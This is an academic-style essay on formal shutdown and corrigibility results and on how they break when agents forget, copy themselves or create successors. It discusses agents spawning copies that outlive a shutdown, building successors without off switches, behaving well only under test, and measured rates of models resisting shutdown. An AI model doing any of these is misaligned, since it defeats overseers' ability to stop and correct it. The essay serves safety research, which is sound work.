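# Hidden assumptions of a fixed single agent in formal alignment results

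## What does it mean for an alignment theorem to assume one fixed agent?

Corrigibility is the property of tolerating or assisting correction by one's overseers, including shutdown, and of preserving this property in any agents one creates. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term to research on artificial intelligence, and a modest body of mathematics has since addressed one part of it, which is when an artificial agent would let people switch it off. Some theorems show that, under certain conditions, an agent defers to a human or at least gains nothing by interfering with its own off switch. Others show that most of the goals an agent might have make it worthwhile to avoid shutdown. Almost all of these theorems describe exactly one decision-maker that stays the same throughout. This is the assumption of a fixed single agent, and software can easily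 violate it.

Suppose a program runs on one server and has a shutdown button that ends its process. Its engineers have proved that the program will halt when it registers a press. The program is also allowed to start other programs, and it starts a second copy of itself on another machine to get through its work faster. When someone presses the button, the first process halts and the second keeps working. The proof is correct, but it covers only the first process, and the engineers wanted all the work to stop.

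A copy, in this sense, is a second running instance with the same parameters and goals as the first, though it may receive different information. A successor agent is any agent that an agent creates or turns itself into, whether or not it is a copy. A subagent is one that works on its creator's behalf. Soares and colleagues list building new agents without shutdown buttons among the ways a capable agent might escape correction, and they note that the original hardware can shut down while a successor that nobody can stop keeps running. *Human Control* (2023) defines its shutdown variable to cover the AI system and any subagents together, so the afternoon's events on the two servers would not count as a shutdown. That definition is sensible, but it leaves open whether a proof about one process can establish the stronger conclusion that the system and all its subagents have shut down.

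### The parts of a decision model

In this literature, an agent is anything that receives observations and picks actions. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions based on what it has observed. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent ranks higher. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by each outcome's probability if the agent takes that action. Most theorems about shutdown assume that the agent picks whichever action has the highest expected utility.

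Suppose finished work has a utility of 10 to the program, unfinished work has a utility of 0, and the engineers will press the button with probability one half. If the program doesn't start a copy, its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Starting a copy takes time and computing power, which reduces utility by 1, but the copy will finish the work whether or not anyone presses the button, so the expected utility is 10 − 1 = 9. The program therefore starts the copy, even though its utility function assigns no penalty to shutdown.

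The standard model for longer stretches of action is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses this model and treats shutdown as a terminal state, which the agent can never leave. It defines a state's POWER as the average value an optimal agent could obtain from that state across many reward functions. If rewards are drawn at random between 0 and 1, a terminal state has a POWER of 1/2, the expected value of a single draw. A state from which the agent can choose between two states to stay in has a POWER of 2/3, the expected value of the better of two draws.

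A theorem about any of these models guarantees its conclusion only where all its hypotheses are true. Three hypotheses matter when agents can copy themselves, forget, or create other agents.

### One agent

The model of Soares and colleagues has three steps. The agent takes an action a₁. The programmers press the button or leave it, and the agent makes an observation o that tells it which. Then the agent takes a final action a₂. Two lines fix what it does:

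A₂(a₁, o) = argmax over a₂ of U(a₁, o, a₂)

A₁ = argmax over a₁ of E[U ; a₁]

"Argmax" picks the option that makes the quantity after it as large as possible, and E[U ; a₁] is the expected utility that follows from a₁. The single-agent assumption enters through the use of one utility function and, at each step, one argmax over one set of actions. It also enters through the probability of each observation, p(o ; a₁), which depends on no choice other than this agent's first action.

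The model includes successors only as consequences of the agent's action. If the agent builds a machine that ignores the button, the model treats this as a result of a₁, and the utility function can penalize it. There is no separate argmax for the machine. This simplification seems fair for a bulldozer with a simple controller, but much less clearly so for a copy of the agent, which observes and chooses in the same way as the original. To include the copy as a chooser, a modeller has to add its action b₁ and replace p(o ; a₁) with p(o ; a₁, b₁). The best a₁ may then depend on b₁, and vice versa.

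One might think that shared goals make this harmless. They don't always. Suppose two copies of a customer-service program each receive the same complaint and neither can see the other. The customer should get exactly one reply. The copies run the same rule on the same input, so each replies with the same probability p, and exactly one reply goes out with probability 2p(1 − p). That is never more than one half. A single agent choosing for both would have one reply and the other stay quiet, and would succeed every time. (The example is an illustration, and assumes the copies have nothing to tell them apart.)

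Even models that appear to contain two parties can have only one decision-maker. In the off-switch game, an agent chooses to act, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) point out in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that in the single-agent version "the agent is the sole decision-maker". That version represents the human with a formula for the probability of approval.

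### Perfect recall

An agent has perfect recall if it never forgets what it knew or what it did. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines this formally. The decision problem is represented as a tree, with a node wherever someone has to choose, and nodes that the agent cannot tell apart are grouped into an information set. The path to each node gives a record of which information sets the agent has passed through and what it did at each. The agent has perfect recall if any two nodes in the same information set have the same record. If the records differ, the agent once had information that distinguished the nodes and has since forgotten it. Absent-mindedness is the extreme form of imperfect recall, in which an agent cannot tell whether it has already faced the present decision, as in the absent-minded driver puzzle.

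An author can assume all this without mentioning memory. The formula for the final action, A₂(a₁, o), takes the first action as an input, so the agent still has access to that action at the last step. Other models define a policy on full histories, which extends the same assumption to everything in the history. If the agent forgets, the modeller has to remove the forgotten inputs and ask what the agent would choose given the rest.

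The MDP is a slightly odd case because the agent doesn't need memory. Turner and colleagues define the available policies as all functions from states to actions, and the present state contains everything that bears on the future. But the agent does have to observe that state in full. If part of the state is whether a copy is running on another machine, and the agent can't check, it must act the same way in both cases. It then can't follow many of the policies in the theorem, possibly including the best one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks are only partly observable, and they leave that case to later work.

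Forgetting and copying are also related. Tewolde and colleagues observe that a team with poor communication can be described as a single forgetful agent, and so can an agent running as several instances when one copy does not know what another just learned. A modeller can therefore treat the two servers as holding two agents with good memories, or one agent with imperfect recall that runs on both. To some extent, then, the modeller can choose whether to drop the assumption of a single agent or the assumption of perfect recall.

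### A fixed population

Anyone who models several agents has to list them. Agrawal and colleagues begin with agents A₁ to Aₙ. Tewolde and colleagues define a game with a set of players and assign every decision node to one of them or to chance. Both lists are set before any moves, and no move changes who is on them.

The program on the server did add a name. There was one agent at noon and two by evening because of a choice the first one made. An action-dependent population is a set of relevant agents, artificial or human, whose members or number depend in this way on what the agent does.

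A standard workaround is to list every agent that could ever exist and give each one decision nodes only on the branches of the tree where it has been created. This works well enough when there is only one possible copy, but if copies can make further copies, the list may be endless. The modeller also still has to specify goals and beliefs for agents that nobody has built.

Some definitions raise a harder problem because they refer to everyone on the list. Agrawal and colleagues use Nash equilibria, which are combinations of choices where no agent would gain by changing only its own choice. They call a group of agents corrigible if all of them waiting is a Nash equilibrium and if, in every equilibrium, each agent likes waiting for the human at least as much as acting or switching off. If one of the options is to create another agent, "each agent" has no settled meaning until the choice is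 made. A similar problem arises for the humans. In the off-switch game, the agent tries to serve one person's preferences, and an action that affects who will be around to have preferences does not fit that description very well.

The three assumptions can fail separately. An agent whose operator wipes its memory every night lacks perfect recall but may still be the only agent. Ten agents with perfect recall and no ability to create more agents violate only the assumption of one agent. Copying is an awkward case partly because starting a copy usually breaks two assumptions at once, and it breaks all three if someone models the copies as one forgetful mind.

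### Assumptions in the text and assumptions in the notation

Some authors state explicitly what they leave out. *Human Control* defines its shutdown problem as a "one-agent two-decision" model. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand when POWER-seeking agents would disempower other agents in their environment. Agrawal and colleagues remark that the decade of earlier work they review "focuses on the case of a single agent".

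Elsewhere the assumption is present only in the symbols or the grammar. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a theorem in 2024 about agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button, and Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, goes through its six hypotheses one at a time:

- The agent's preferences do not depend on which other options are on the menu.
- They are transitive.
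- The agent favours a higher chance of the thing it prefers.
- Moving probability between equally good prospects makes no difference to it.
- It plans by backward induction, predicting its later choices and choosing now in the light of them.
- It does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only what follows.

If all six hold, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects if the button stays unpressed to the outcome it expects if the button is pressed will act to prevent the press.

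None of the six specifies how many agents there are. Yet backward induction has the agent predict what *it* would choose at the next step, which presupposes that there will be exactly one next chooser and that it will be the same agent. Suppose the program on the first server expects to halt while its copy continues. The hypothesis as worded doesn't determine whose choice the program should predict. Thorstad argues instead that the theorem needs substantial further assumptions before it can support the claim that agents on the verge of causing an existential catastrophe would be hard to shut down. Both criticisms are consistent with the theorem but cast doubt on how far it can be applied.

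An assumption that appears only in the notation is harder to assess, because the authors haven't said what they think happens without it. To find out, a reader has to check the proof for a step that uses the assumption, and sometimes no step does.

### Survives, repairable, fails

A theorem's conclusion can still be true when one of its assumptions is false. If a proof shows that C follows from H, and H turns out to be false, there are three possibilities. The proof may never have needed H, in which case it still supports C. If it did need H, it no longer supports C, which may be false or may be true for some other reason.

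A theorem *survives* if the proof goes through unchanged. In the simplest version of their model, Soares and colleagues give the agent a high fixed payoff for shutting down after a press and a low one for anything else. Now let the agent forget its first action. It still observes the press, and shutting down still pays more, whatever it did earlier. The conclusion that it shuts down when it observes a press therefore survives forgetting. (Soares and colleagues do not discuss this case, but the step is a short one.)

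A theorem is *repairable* if its proof works once a stated condition is added. Suppose the safe way to shut down depends on what the agent did first. If it started heavy machinery, it should bring the machinery to a halt before cutting the power; otherwise, it can cut the power at once. An agent that has forgotten what it did may do the wrong thing. The result holds again if we add the condition that the final observation includes a reliable log of earlier actions. In a published example, Agrawal and colleagues prove that agents who would each wait for the human when alone will also wait when together, provided their payoffs are additive, meaning that the value of both acting is the sum of the values of each acting alone. The proof works because the other agent's contribution is then the same whichever action an agent takes, so it cancels when the agent compares its options.

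A theorem *fails* without one of its assumptions if there is a counterexample, meaning a case in which the other hypotheses are true but the conclusion is false. Agrawal and colleagues find such cases when payoffs are not additive. In their worked example, two agents each control an advertising campaign. Each would ask the human manager before launching if the other were switched off, but in the only equilibrium without randomisation, both launch without asking. Such a counterexample shows that the conclusion does not hold in general, but not how often it fails in practice.

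The failure of a reassuring theorem is bad news for safety, but the failure of a warning may not be good news. In the server example, with its invented figures, the program gets 9 whether or not someone presses the button once the copy is running, so it has no reason to resist. A theorem predicting resistance would be false of this agent, and a test that monitored only the first process would show perfect compliance while the copy continued the work.

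### How present systems differ from the model

A language model is a file of parameters, and an operator can run the same file in thousands of conversations at once. Each instance has only the text in its context to work from, and that context is limited in length. The model may not have written that text. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) cut recorded work sessions off partway, inserted a shutdown request, and gave them to models that had not necessarily produced them. Some systems also forget by design. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical assistant built to delete what it learns about unsuitable blood donors.

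In 63,000 tests on seven models, Biyani and colleagues found non-compliance rates of 0.8% and 3.6% on two sets of benchmark tasks and 1.4% in real developers' sessions. The highest overall rate for any model in any setting was 11.7%, though some kinds of request had higher rates. Thorstad reports an earlier experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which three models resisted between 88% and 95% of the time, though clearer instructions removed most or all of the resistance. If each of a hundred instances had a 0.8% chance of carrying on, and their responses were independent, the chance that at least one would carry on is about 55%. Copies tend to err together, so the real chance is probably lower.

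Agents already start other agents to handle parts of a task. Anthropic expects that AI systems could soon design, build and train more capable successors on their own, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). The success rate in replication tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate outside the laboratory. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) at Anthropic found that by October 2026 the strongest models could complete the whole replication sequence in simplified tests. They write that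 a replicator spread across cheap household devices would have no central point at which to shut it off.

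## How should an agent choose when it forgets or has copies?

If an agent with perfect recall makes the best plan at the outset and reconsiders partway through, the plan will still be best. Proofs about shutdown rely on this when they work backwards from an agent's last choice to its first. If an agent forgets, its best plan may differ from its best choice in the moment, and game theorists have argued since the 1990s about which it should follow. Their argument also applies to copies that can't communicate, since a modeller can treat them as one forgetful agent.

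### Perfect recall and Kuhn's theorem

*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) breaks perfect recall into three conditions: agents never forget what they did, they never forget what they knew, and past, present and future have an unambiguous meaning for them. Absent-mindedness violates the third condition because two decision points on the same path fall into the same information set, so the agent can't distinguish "now" from "later".

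Memory also affects what an agent can achieve by randomising. An agent can use a mixed strategy, which means choosing a complete plan at random at the start and following it to the end. Or it can use a behavioural strategy, which means randomising afresh at each decision. In 1953 Harold Kuhn proved that an agent with perfect recall can produce the same distributions of outcomes with either method, whatever the other players do. To imitate a mixed strategy while randomising at each decision, the agent looks at what it has done so far, discards the plans that would have had it do something else, and picks each next action with the probability it has among the remaining plans. An agent that has forgotten what it did can't rule out plans this way, so it may not be able to reproduce the mixed strategy's outcomes.

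Tewolde and colleagues illustrate the failure with a forgetful footballer taking a penalty. The footballer picks a side before the whistle and again just before the kick, having forgotten the earlier choice, and the shot works only if the two choices match. If the footballer tosses one coin at the start to decide between "left both times" and "right both times", the choices always match and the goalkeeper still can't predict the side. If the footballer tosses a coin at each decision, the choices match only half the time. The single coin toss is a form of memory, since both choices depend on its result. For two copies of a program, a random number given to both in advance would serve the same purpose.

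Absent-mindedness also breaks the equivalence in the other direction. A plan names one action for each information set, so an agent that picks one plan at random takes the same action every time it visits a given set, while an agent that randomises on each visit can vary its action. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, reproduce Isbell's 1957 result that a lone decision-maker never gains by randomising unless it is absent-minded. The paper also contains an example that has been debated since.

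### The absent-minded driver

A driver leaving a bar has to take the second exit off the highway to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. A driver who passes both exits spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and the driver knows in advance that on reaching one they won't remember whether they have already passed another.

No deterministic plan gets the driver home. Always exiting gives 0 and always continuing gives 1. Suppose instead that the driver continues with probability p at each junction. The expected payoff is

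0 × (1 − p) + 4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p².

This is largest where its slope, 4 − 6p, is zero, so the best plan is to continue with probability 2/3, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3.

Suppose first that the driver cannot randomise and planned to continue, but reconsiders on reaching a junction. Under the plan the driver passes both junctions, so this one seems equally likely to be either. Exiting now is then worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, which is more than the 1 from following the plan. The plan now looks like a mistake, even though the driver wants the same things as before and has learned nothing, having always known that they would reach a junction.

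Randomising doesn't remove the conflict. Let α be the probability that the driver assigns to being at the first junction. This is a self-locating probability: it concerns where the driver is (or when, or which copy) in a situation whose layout they already know. Continuing with probability p from here on is worth

α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p),

which is largest at p = (7α − 3)/6α, provided that this isn't negative. The planned 2/3 comes out best only if α = 1, meaning that the driver is certain they haven't passed a junction yet. But a driver who follows the plan reaches the first junction on every trip and the second on two trips in three, so 60% of all the junctions they ever reach are first ones. With α = 0.6, the formula recommends continuing with probability 1/3, half of what the driver planned.

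### What a choice at one junction settles

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry deny that there is any inconsistency. The formula above assumes that a driver who picks a new p now will also use it at the next junction. They argue that the driver can determine only the action at the current junction. Suppose the driver assumes that they continue with probability 2/3 at the other one. Exiting here is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 0.6 × (⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1) + 0.4 × 1, which is also 1.6, so the driver has no reason to depart from the plan.

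This is the causal treatment of the problem, in which an agent counts only what its present act causes. Evidential decision theory also counts what the act indicates. The driver has the same information at both junctions, so choosing a rule at one is evidence of choosing the same rule at the other. *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, relates the case to Newcomb-like problems, in which a choice is correlated with something it doesn't cause. In the driver's case, the correlation comes from imperfect memory alone.

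The figure of 0.6, which comes from counting visits to junctions, is also open to dispute. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, a reply to their critics, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) discuss an alternative from Grove and Halpern, which divides the probability of each trip equally among the junctions on it. Under the best plan, this makes α equal to 2/3. The same disagreement arises in philosophy over the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters wake a sleeper once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between. On waking, she should think heads has a probability of 1/3 if she counts awakenings, and 1/2 if she divides each outcome's probability equally among its awakenings.

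The table gives the chance of continuing under each combination of views. The 0.53 and 0.74 rows are illustrative calculations from the same payoffs.

| How the driver finds α | What the present choice settles | Chance of continuing | Average payoff per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts visits | This junction only | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Counts visits | This junction and any later one | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| Counts visits | Both junctions, past or future | 0.53 | 1.28 |
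| Divides each trip | This junction only | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| Divides each trip | Both junctions, past or future | 2/3 | 1.33 |

Two of the combinations reproduce the plan, one causal and the other evidential. A driver who counts visits and treats the choice as settling both junctions does worse, because they maximise the average payoff per junction reached instead of per trip. The two averages differ only because the driver's choice affects how many junctions they reach. If every trip contained two decisions regardless of the driver's choice, the two ways of finding α would agree, and the best rule per decision would also be the best rule per trip. So these disputes matter most for an agent whose choices affect how often it, or a copy of it, will choose again, such as an agent that can copy itself.

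Piccione and Rubinstein conclude that decision theory has no sharp answer to this question and that several analyses are reasonable. For AI agents, Tewolde and colleagues favour judging a choice by its effect on expected utility calculated before the game starts. That seems right for a developer who has to pick one policy for every instance of a system, but it doesn't guarantee that the system will reason the same way once it is running.

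### Copies as one forgetful agent

Isbell's paper also interpreted the forgetful decision-maker as an organisation whose members share the same interests, act on different occasions and can't pass everything on to each other. Under this interpretation, nobody has to forget anything. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) treat teams this way. In their example, someone rolls a die with the faces 0, 1 and 2, and then Alice and Bob each choose a side of a coin. They win by matching if the roll is even and by differing if it is odd. If neither sees anything, their best strategy is to match, which wins two times in three. In another version, Alice can tell a 2 from the lower numbers and Bob sees her coin but not the die, yet they still can't win more often than that. Mathematically, the pair is one player who knows something about the die when making the first choice and has forgotten it by the second.

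Copies fit the same description if they share a goal but not information. Each distinct set of inputs a copy might receive becomes an information set. The shared policy becomes the strategy, and the shared goal becomes the payoff. Two copies that receive identical inputs occupy the same information set, so the merged agent is absent-minded.

A decision tree puts every move in sequence, so if two copies act at the same moment, the modeller can place either one first, as long as the second learns nothing about the first one's move. The two customer-service copies that should send exactly one reply between them then become one agent that visits the same information set exactly twice. The number of visits is fixed because each copy acts regardless of what the other does, so the driver's puzzle about α doesn't arise. The driver's number of visits can vary, because a driver who exits at the first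 junction never reaches the second.

It also matters whether anything distinguishes the copies. Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, argues that modellers should never put two points on the same path into one information set. The driver then becomes two agents, each equally likely to act first and each taking the other's behaviour as given. If both must behave alike, the only equilibrium is the familiar 2/3. But Piccione and Rubinstein point out another equilibrium, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Half the time the one that continues comes first and they get home, so the average payoff is 2. Two copies with different serial numbers could achieve this, unlike a single forgetful driver.

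The merged model represents shutdown poorly. A path in a decision tree ends for all copies at once, but halting one of two copies removes only that copy's later decisions, and the merged agent continues. A theorem about whether "the agent" shuts down would then apply to all the copies together and would not settle whether anyone can stop a particular one.

Copies can't be treated as a single agent when their goals differ. *Different senses in which two AIs can be the same*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of two AI systems debating in front of a third that acts as judge. All three may have the same weights, but training gives them different incentives. Copies with the same goal can also conflict if that goal refers to whoever holds it, as when each copy's goal is to keep itself running. A formal model has to treat such copies as separate players. Identifying the players may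 be difficult in practice, because what looks like a single AI agent is often already an ensemble of instances based on several models, as the legal scholars Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) observe in *How to Count AIs*.

### Stable choices and how hard they are to find

Tewolde and colleagues compare three standards for a forgetful player's strategy. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing their whole strategy. In an EDT equilibrium, named after evidential decision theory, no player can gain by changing what they do at one information set on every visit. In a CDT equilibrium, named after causal decision theory, no player can gain by changing what they do at an information set on a single visit. Every Nash equilibrium is an EDT equilibrium and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium, but the reverse doesn't hold.

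In one of their examples, an absent-minded driver earns 6 by continuing twice and exiting at the third junction, and nothing otherwise. Always exiting is a CDT equilibrium, because a driver who deviated once by continuing would exit at the next junction and still earn 0. It isn't an EDT equilibrium, because a driver who switched to a coin toss at every junction would earn 6 × ⅛ = 0.75 on average.

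Evidential reasoning still allows some bad equilibria. Suppose an agent chooses left or right at two different information sets and forgets the earlier choice. It gets 2 if it goes right both times, 1 if it goes left both times, and 0 otherwise. Going left twice is stable by both the causal and the evidential standard, because changing only one choice lowers the payoff from 1 to 0. The loss grows without limit as the payoff for going right twice increases. Copies that see different inputs can get stuck in the same way if each takes the others' behaviour as given.

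A forgetful agent acting alone always has an optimal strategy. When it has opponents, there may be no Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies, as in the game between the footballer and the goalkeeper. There may also be no EDT equilibrium, but a CDT equilibrium always exists.

Finding good strategies is also harder when an agent forgets. An algorithm can solve any one-player problem with perfect recall in time polynomial in the size of the tree. With imperfect recall, even approximating the best achievable payoff is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient on all large problems. Computer scientists believe it is harder still to decide whether a game with several forgetful players has a Nash equilibrium. For a lone agent, an approximate CDT equilibrium is easy to compute if rough precision is enough.

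In 2026 Tewolde and colleagues published the first benchmarks for such problems, a set of 61 instances including some about testing agents in simulation and handling private data. A commercial solver searching for the true optimum failed on all but tiny instances, while methods that search for CDT equilibria worked on much larger ones. The best of these methods was regret matching, which favours actions in proportion to how much better they would have done so far than the agent's actual choices. It often converged orders of magnitude faster than gradient descent, and its strategies were at least as good. A theorem about agents with optimal policies therefore assumes much more about a forgetful agent than about one with perfect recall. A real system may well end up with a policy that is only locally stable.

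### When remembering makes things worse

Memory can't reduce the best payoff available to a lone agent, since the agent can ignore what it remembers. In *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) measure how much memory can add. In one example, Lenny has to choose left for the first half of a series of rounds and right for the second half, and his memory resets after each round. He would always succeed with memory, but without it he can do no better than toss a coin each time, which over ten rounds succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. Berker and colleagues prove that a lone agent loses nothing by forgetting if it is not absent-minded and no chance events occur.

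When an agent interacts with other players, restoring its memory can hurt everyone, including the agent. Suppose Alice is considering giving her money to an investment bot called Bobble, starting with a free trial. If Bobble cheats during the trial, the game ends and Alice gets a little compensation. If it cheats afterwards, it steals her money. A Bobble that can't remember whether the trial is over does best to behave well throughout, because cheating would probably get it caught in the trial. Alice can work this out, so she invests and both profit. With perfect recall, Bobble would behave well in the trial and then steal the money, so Alice, expecting this, doesn't invest. Berker and colleagues prove that restoring memory can reduce both players' payoffs to an arbitrarily small fraction of their former level.

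Safety tests in simulation depend on the same effect, since an agent that can tell a test from deployment can behave well only during the test. Some shutdown proposals also rely on forgetting during training. A theorem that assumes perfect recall may therefore be too optimistic or too pessimistic about an agent that forgets. Schlegel and Sun suggest that AI agents could use secure hardware to commit themselves to forgetting, because without such a constraint an agent could keep a hidden copy of what it had promised to forget.

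### Which future counts

The copies discussed so far share a payoff. But when an agent is about to copy itself, we first have to decide what its payoff should be when it has several futures. Laurent Orseau addressed this question in two papers, *The Multi-Slot Framework* and *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents*, both in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014), the conference proceedings edited by Goertzel, Orseau and Snaider.

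The framework describes a world of numbered slots, which can be thought of as computers. Each slot is empty or holds an agent's program and memory. At every step the agents act, the environment copies or deletes the contents of slots, and each remaining agent receives an observation with a reward. An agent doesn't see its slot number, so it has to estimate the probability that it is in each slot from how likely an agent there would be to have its history. Self-locating probability is therefore built into the model. To keep the math tractable, Orseau assumes that the agents can't affect one another.

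In the ordinary model, an agent's future is the series of rewards it will receive. When the agent can be copied, Orseau lists many candidates for its future: the rewards in the slot it occupies now, those in a slot chosen in advance, those of its first copy, those of all its copies, or those of whichever copy fares worst. A slot-centred agent cares about a particular slot and ignores copies elsewhere. Orseau has the copy-centred agent average rewards over all its copies because the total could be infinite if copies multiplied fast enough.

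The teleportation paper tests these agents in two thought experiments. In one, the agent can stay where it is for a reward of R′ or have the environment move it to another slot for a reward of R. The copy-centred agent moves whenever R is larger than R′, while an agent that cares about its current slot never moves if R′ is positive.

In the other experiment, the transfer leaves the original behind for one step. The new copy gets R, while the original gets nothing and the environment then deletes it. Let γ be the discount factor, a number below 1 by which the agent multiplies rewards for each step of delay. If a copy-centred agent takes every opportunity to transfer, its value V satisfies V = ½ × 0 + ½ × (R + γV), so V = R/(2 − γ). Staying put for ever is worth R′/(1 − γ). The agent therefore transfers only if

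R > R′(2 − γ)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, the reward for transferring has to be more than 11 times the reward for staying, and with γ = 0.99, more than 101 times. Orseau comments that even the brief existence of a copy with poor prospects strongly affects the agent's choice.

That effect comes from averaging the copies' rewards. As an illustration, if the agent added them up instead, V would equal 0 + R + γV, or R/(1 − γ), and the agent would transfer whenever R was larger than R′. The rewards and the environment are the same in both cases, but the threshold R must exceed for the agent to accept the deletion of one instance differs by a factor of 11 or 101. A shutdown theorem that refers to an agent's expected future utility does not determine this threshold unless it also specifies how to combine the copies' rewards.

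Orseau also considers AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which learns about its environment from its own history and maximises expected reward. In both experiments, AIXI chooses whichever option gives more reward once it has enough experience. Any instance with a history to consult has survived every earlier transfer, so AIXI never expects to be the copy that the environment deletes.

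## Does utility indifference survive when the agent can create or copy agents?

Orseau's copy-centred agent demands many times its usual reward before it accepts the deletion of one instance. Utility indifference is meant to make an agent accept shutdown without any such compensation. The designer adds a correction to the agent's utility so that it expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses its shutdown button. The agent then has no reason to prevent or cause the button press. This result holds for a single agent that remembers its history and builds nothing. "Corrigibility" pointed out in 2015 that an agent that can build other machines has no reason to make them obey the button.

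### Armstrong's correction

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. A capable AI that planned to defect would first take control of the explosives or the person. If it valued being blown up exactly as much as defecting successfully, it would probably skip that step, because a simpler plan has fewer ways to fail. The person could then still press the detonator.

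Setting the two values equal by hand would require knowing what the AI stands to gain from defecting. Armstrong's construction avoids this. Take an event X that either happens (X = 1) or doesn't (X = 0), and arrange for X = 1 to set off the explosives. Then sort the possible worlds into groups, putting two worlds in the same group if their histories are identical up to X. For each group E, let U(E₁) be the average utility of the worlds where X = 1, weighted by their probability, and U(E₀) the average for the worlds where X = 0. Leave the X = 0 worlds alone, and replace the utility u of each X = 1 world with

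v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀).

If a group averages 4 with the explosion and 10 without it, every explosion world in that group gains 6. In a group that averages 3 with the explosion and 5 without it, every explosion world gains 2. Both halves of every group then have the same average, so the agent's decisions before X don't depend on how likely X is. Applying the correction requires access to u, but not an understanding of it.

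The construction's grouping step assumes perfect recall, because the size of each correction depends on everything that has happened up to X. Armstrong doubted that humans could sort the worlds themselves and thought the AI would be much better at it, but warned that delegating the task to it could be dangerous.

### Five desiderata and one formula

Soares and colleagues applied the idea to a shutdown button in their three-step model, in which the agent acts once before a possible press (a₁) and once after it (a₂). They start with two utility functions. U_N describes the agent's normal task, and the programmers don't fully trust it. U_S rewards shutting down. The aim is to combine them into a single function U that meets five desiderata:

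1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause a press.
4. It has an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

Later statements of the problem often omit the fourth requirement, that the agent preserve its safety measures. Thornley's version requires only that the agent shut down when someone presses the button, not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thorstad also sets the fourth requirement aside.

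A fixed payoff for shutting down can easily violate the second or third desideratum. Suppose the task is worth 10. If shutting down after a press is worth 4, the agent will pay something to keep the programmers from pressing. If it is worth 20, the agent will pay to make them press, and if it can't reach the button itself, it may do something harmful enough that they press it. The payoff therefore has to track what the agent could otherwise expect. Soares and colleagues define

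U = U_N if nobody presses the button,

U = U_S + f(a₁) if somebody does,

where

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press ; a₁] − E[U_S | press ; a₁].

The first term of f adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press, and the second subtracts what it expects from U_S after a press. By the time the agent chooses a₂, f(a₁) is a constant and can't affect the choice. After a press, the agent therefore chooses the action with the highest expected U_S, which meets the first desideratum.

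Their Theorem 4 is about the first action. Write v_N(a₁) for E[U_N | no press ; a₁], the value of the agent's normal task if nobody presses. The proof has three steps:

- If nobody presses, U is the same as U_N, so the agent expects v_N(a₁).
- If somebody presses, the agent expects E[U_S | press ; a₁] + f(a₁). When we substitute the formula for f, the two U_S terms cancel and v_N(a₁) is left.
- The overall expected utility is a weighted average of two equal numbers, so it is v_N(a₁) whatever the probability of a press.

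The agent therefore picks the action with the highest v_N and won't give up any v_N to make a press more or less likely. It behaves like a U_N-maximiser that believes nobody will ever press the button. A press and no press must both have nonzero probability, since otherwise one of the averages is undefined.

None of these steps limits what a₁ can create. The agent could build a hundred machines, and the two U_S terms would still cancel. Theorem 4 therefore still holds when the agent creates successors, as long as the model includes them only as consequences of a₁, without choices of their own. But the same cancellation prevents the agent from meeting the fourth desideratum.

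### What the agent will pay for an obedient successor

Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that, at the start of a construction project, is about to write the software for the heavy machinery. It could include a routine that safely halts the machines when someone presses the button. Suppose, with invented figures, that writing this routine takes time and lowers U_N from 100 to 99. After a press, U_S is 0 if the machines halt and −1,000 if they keep going.

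| | Writes the routine | Leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| U_N without a press | 99 | 100 |
| U_S after a press | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction f | 99 | 1,100 |
| Total after a press | 99 | 100 |

Leaving the routine out is better by 1, whether or not the button is pressed. The penalty of 1,000 has no effect because the correction grows to offset it.

Theorem 6 generalises this. Let ε be the amount of v_N the agent gives up by making its successor obedient, and let δ be the resulting gain in expected U_S after a press. By Theorem 4, the agent compares actions only by v_N, which doesn't include δ. So it chooses the disobedient successor however small ε is and however large δ is.

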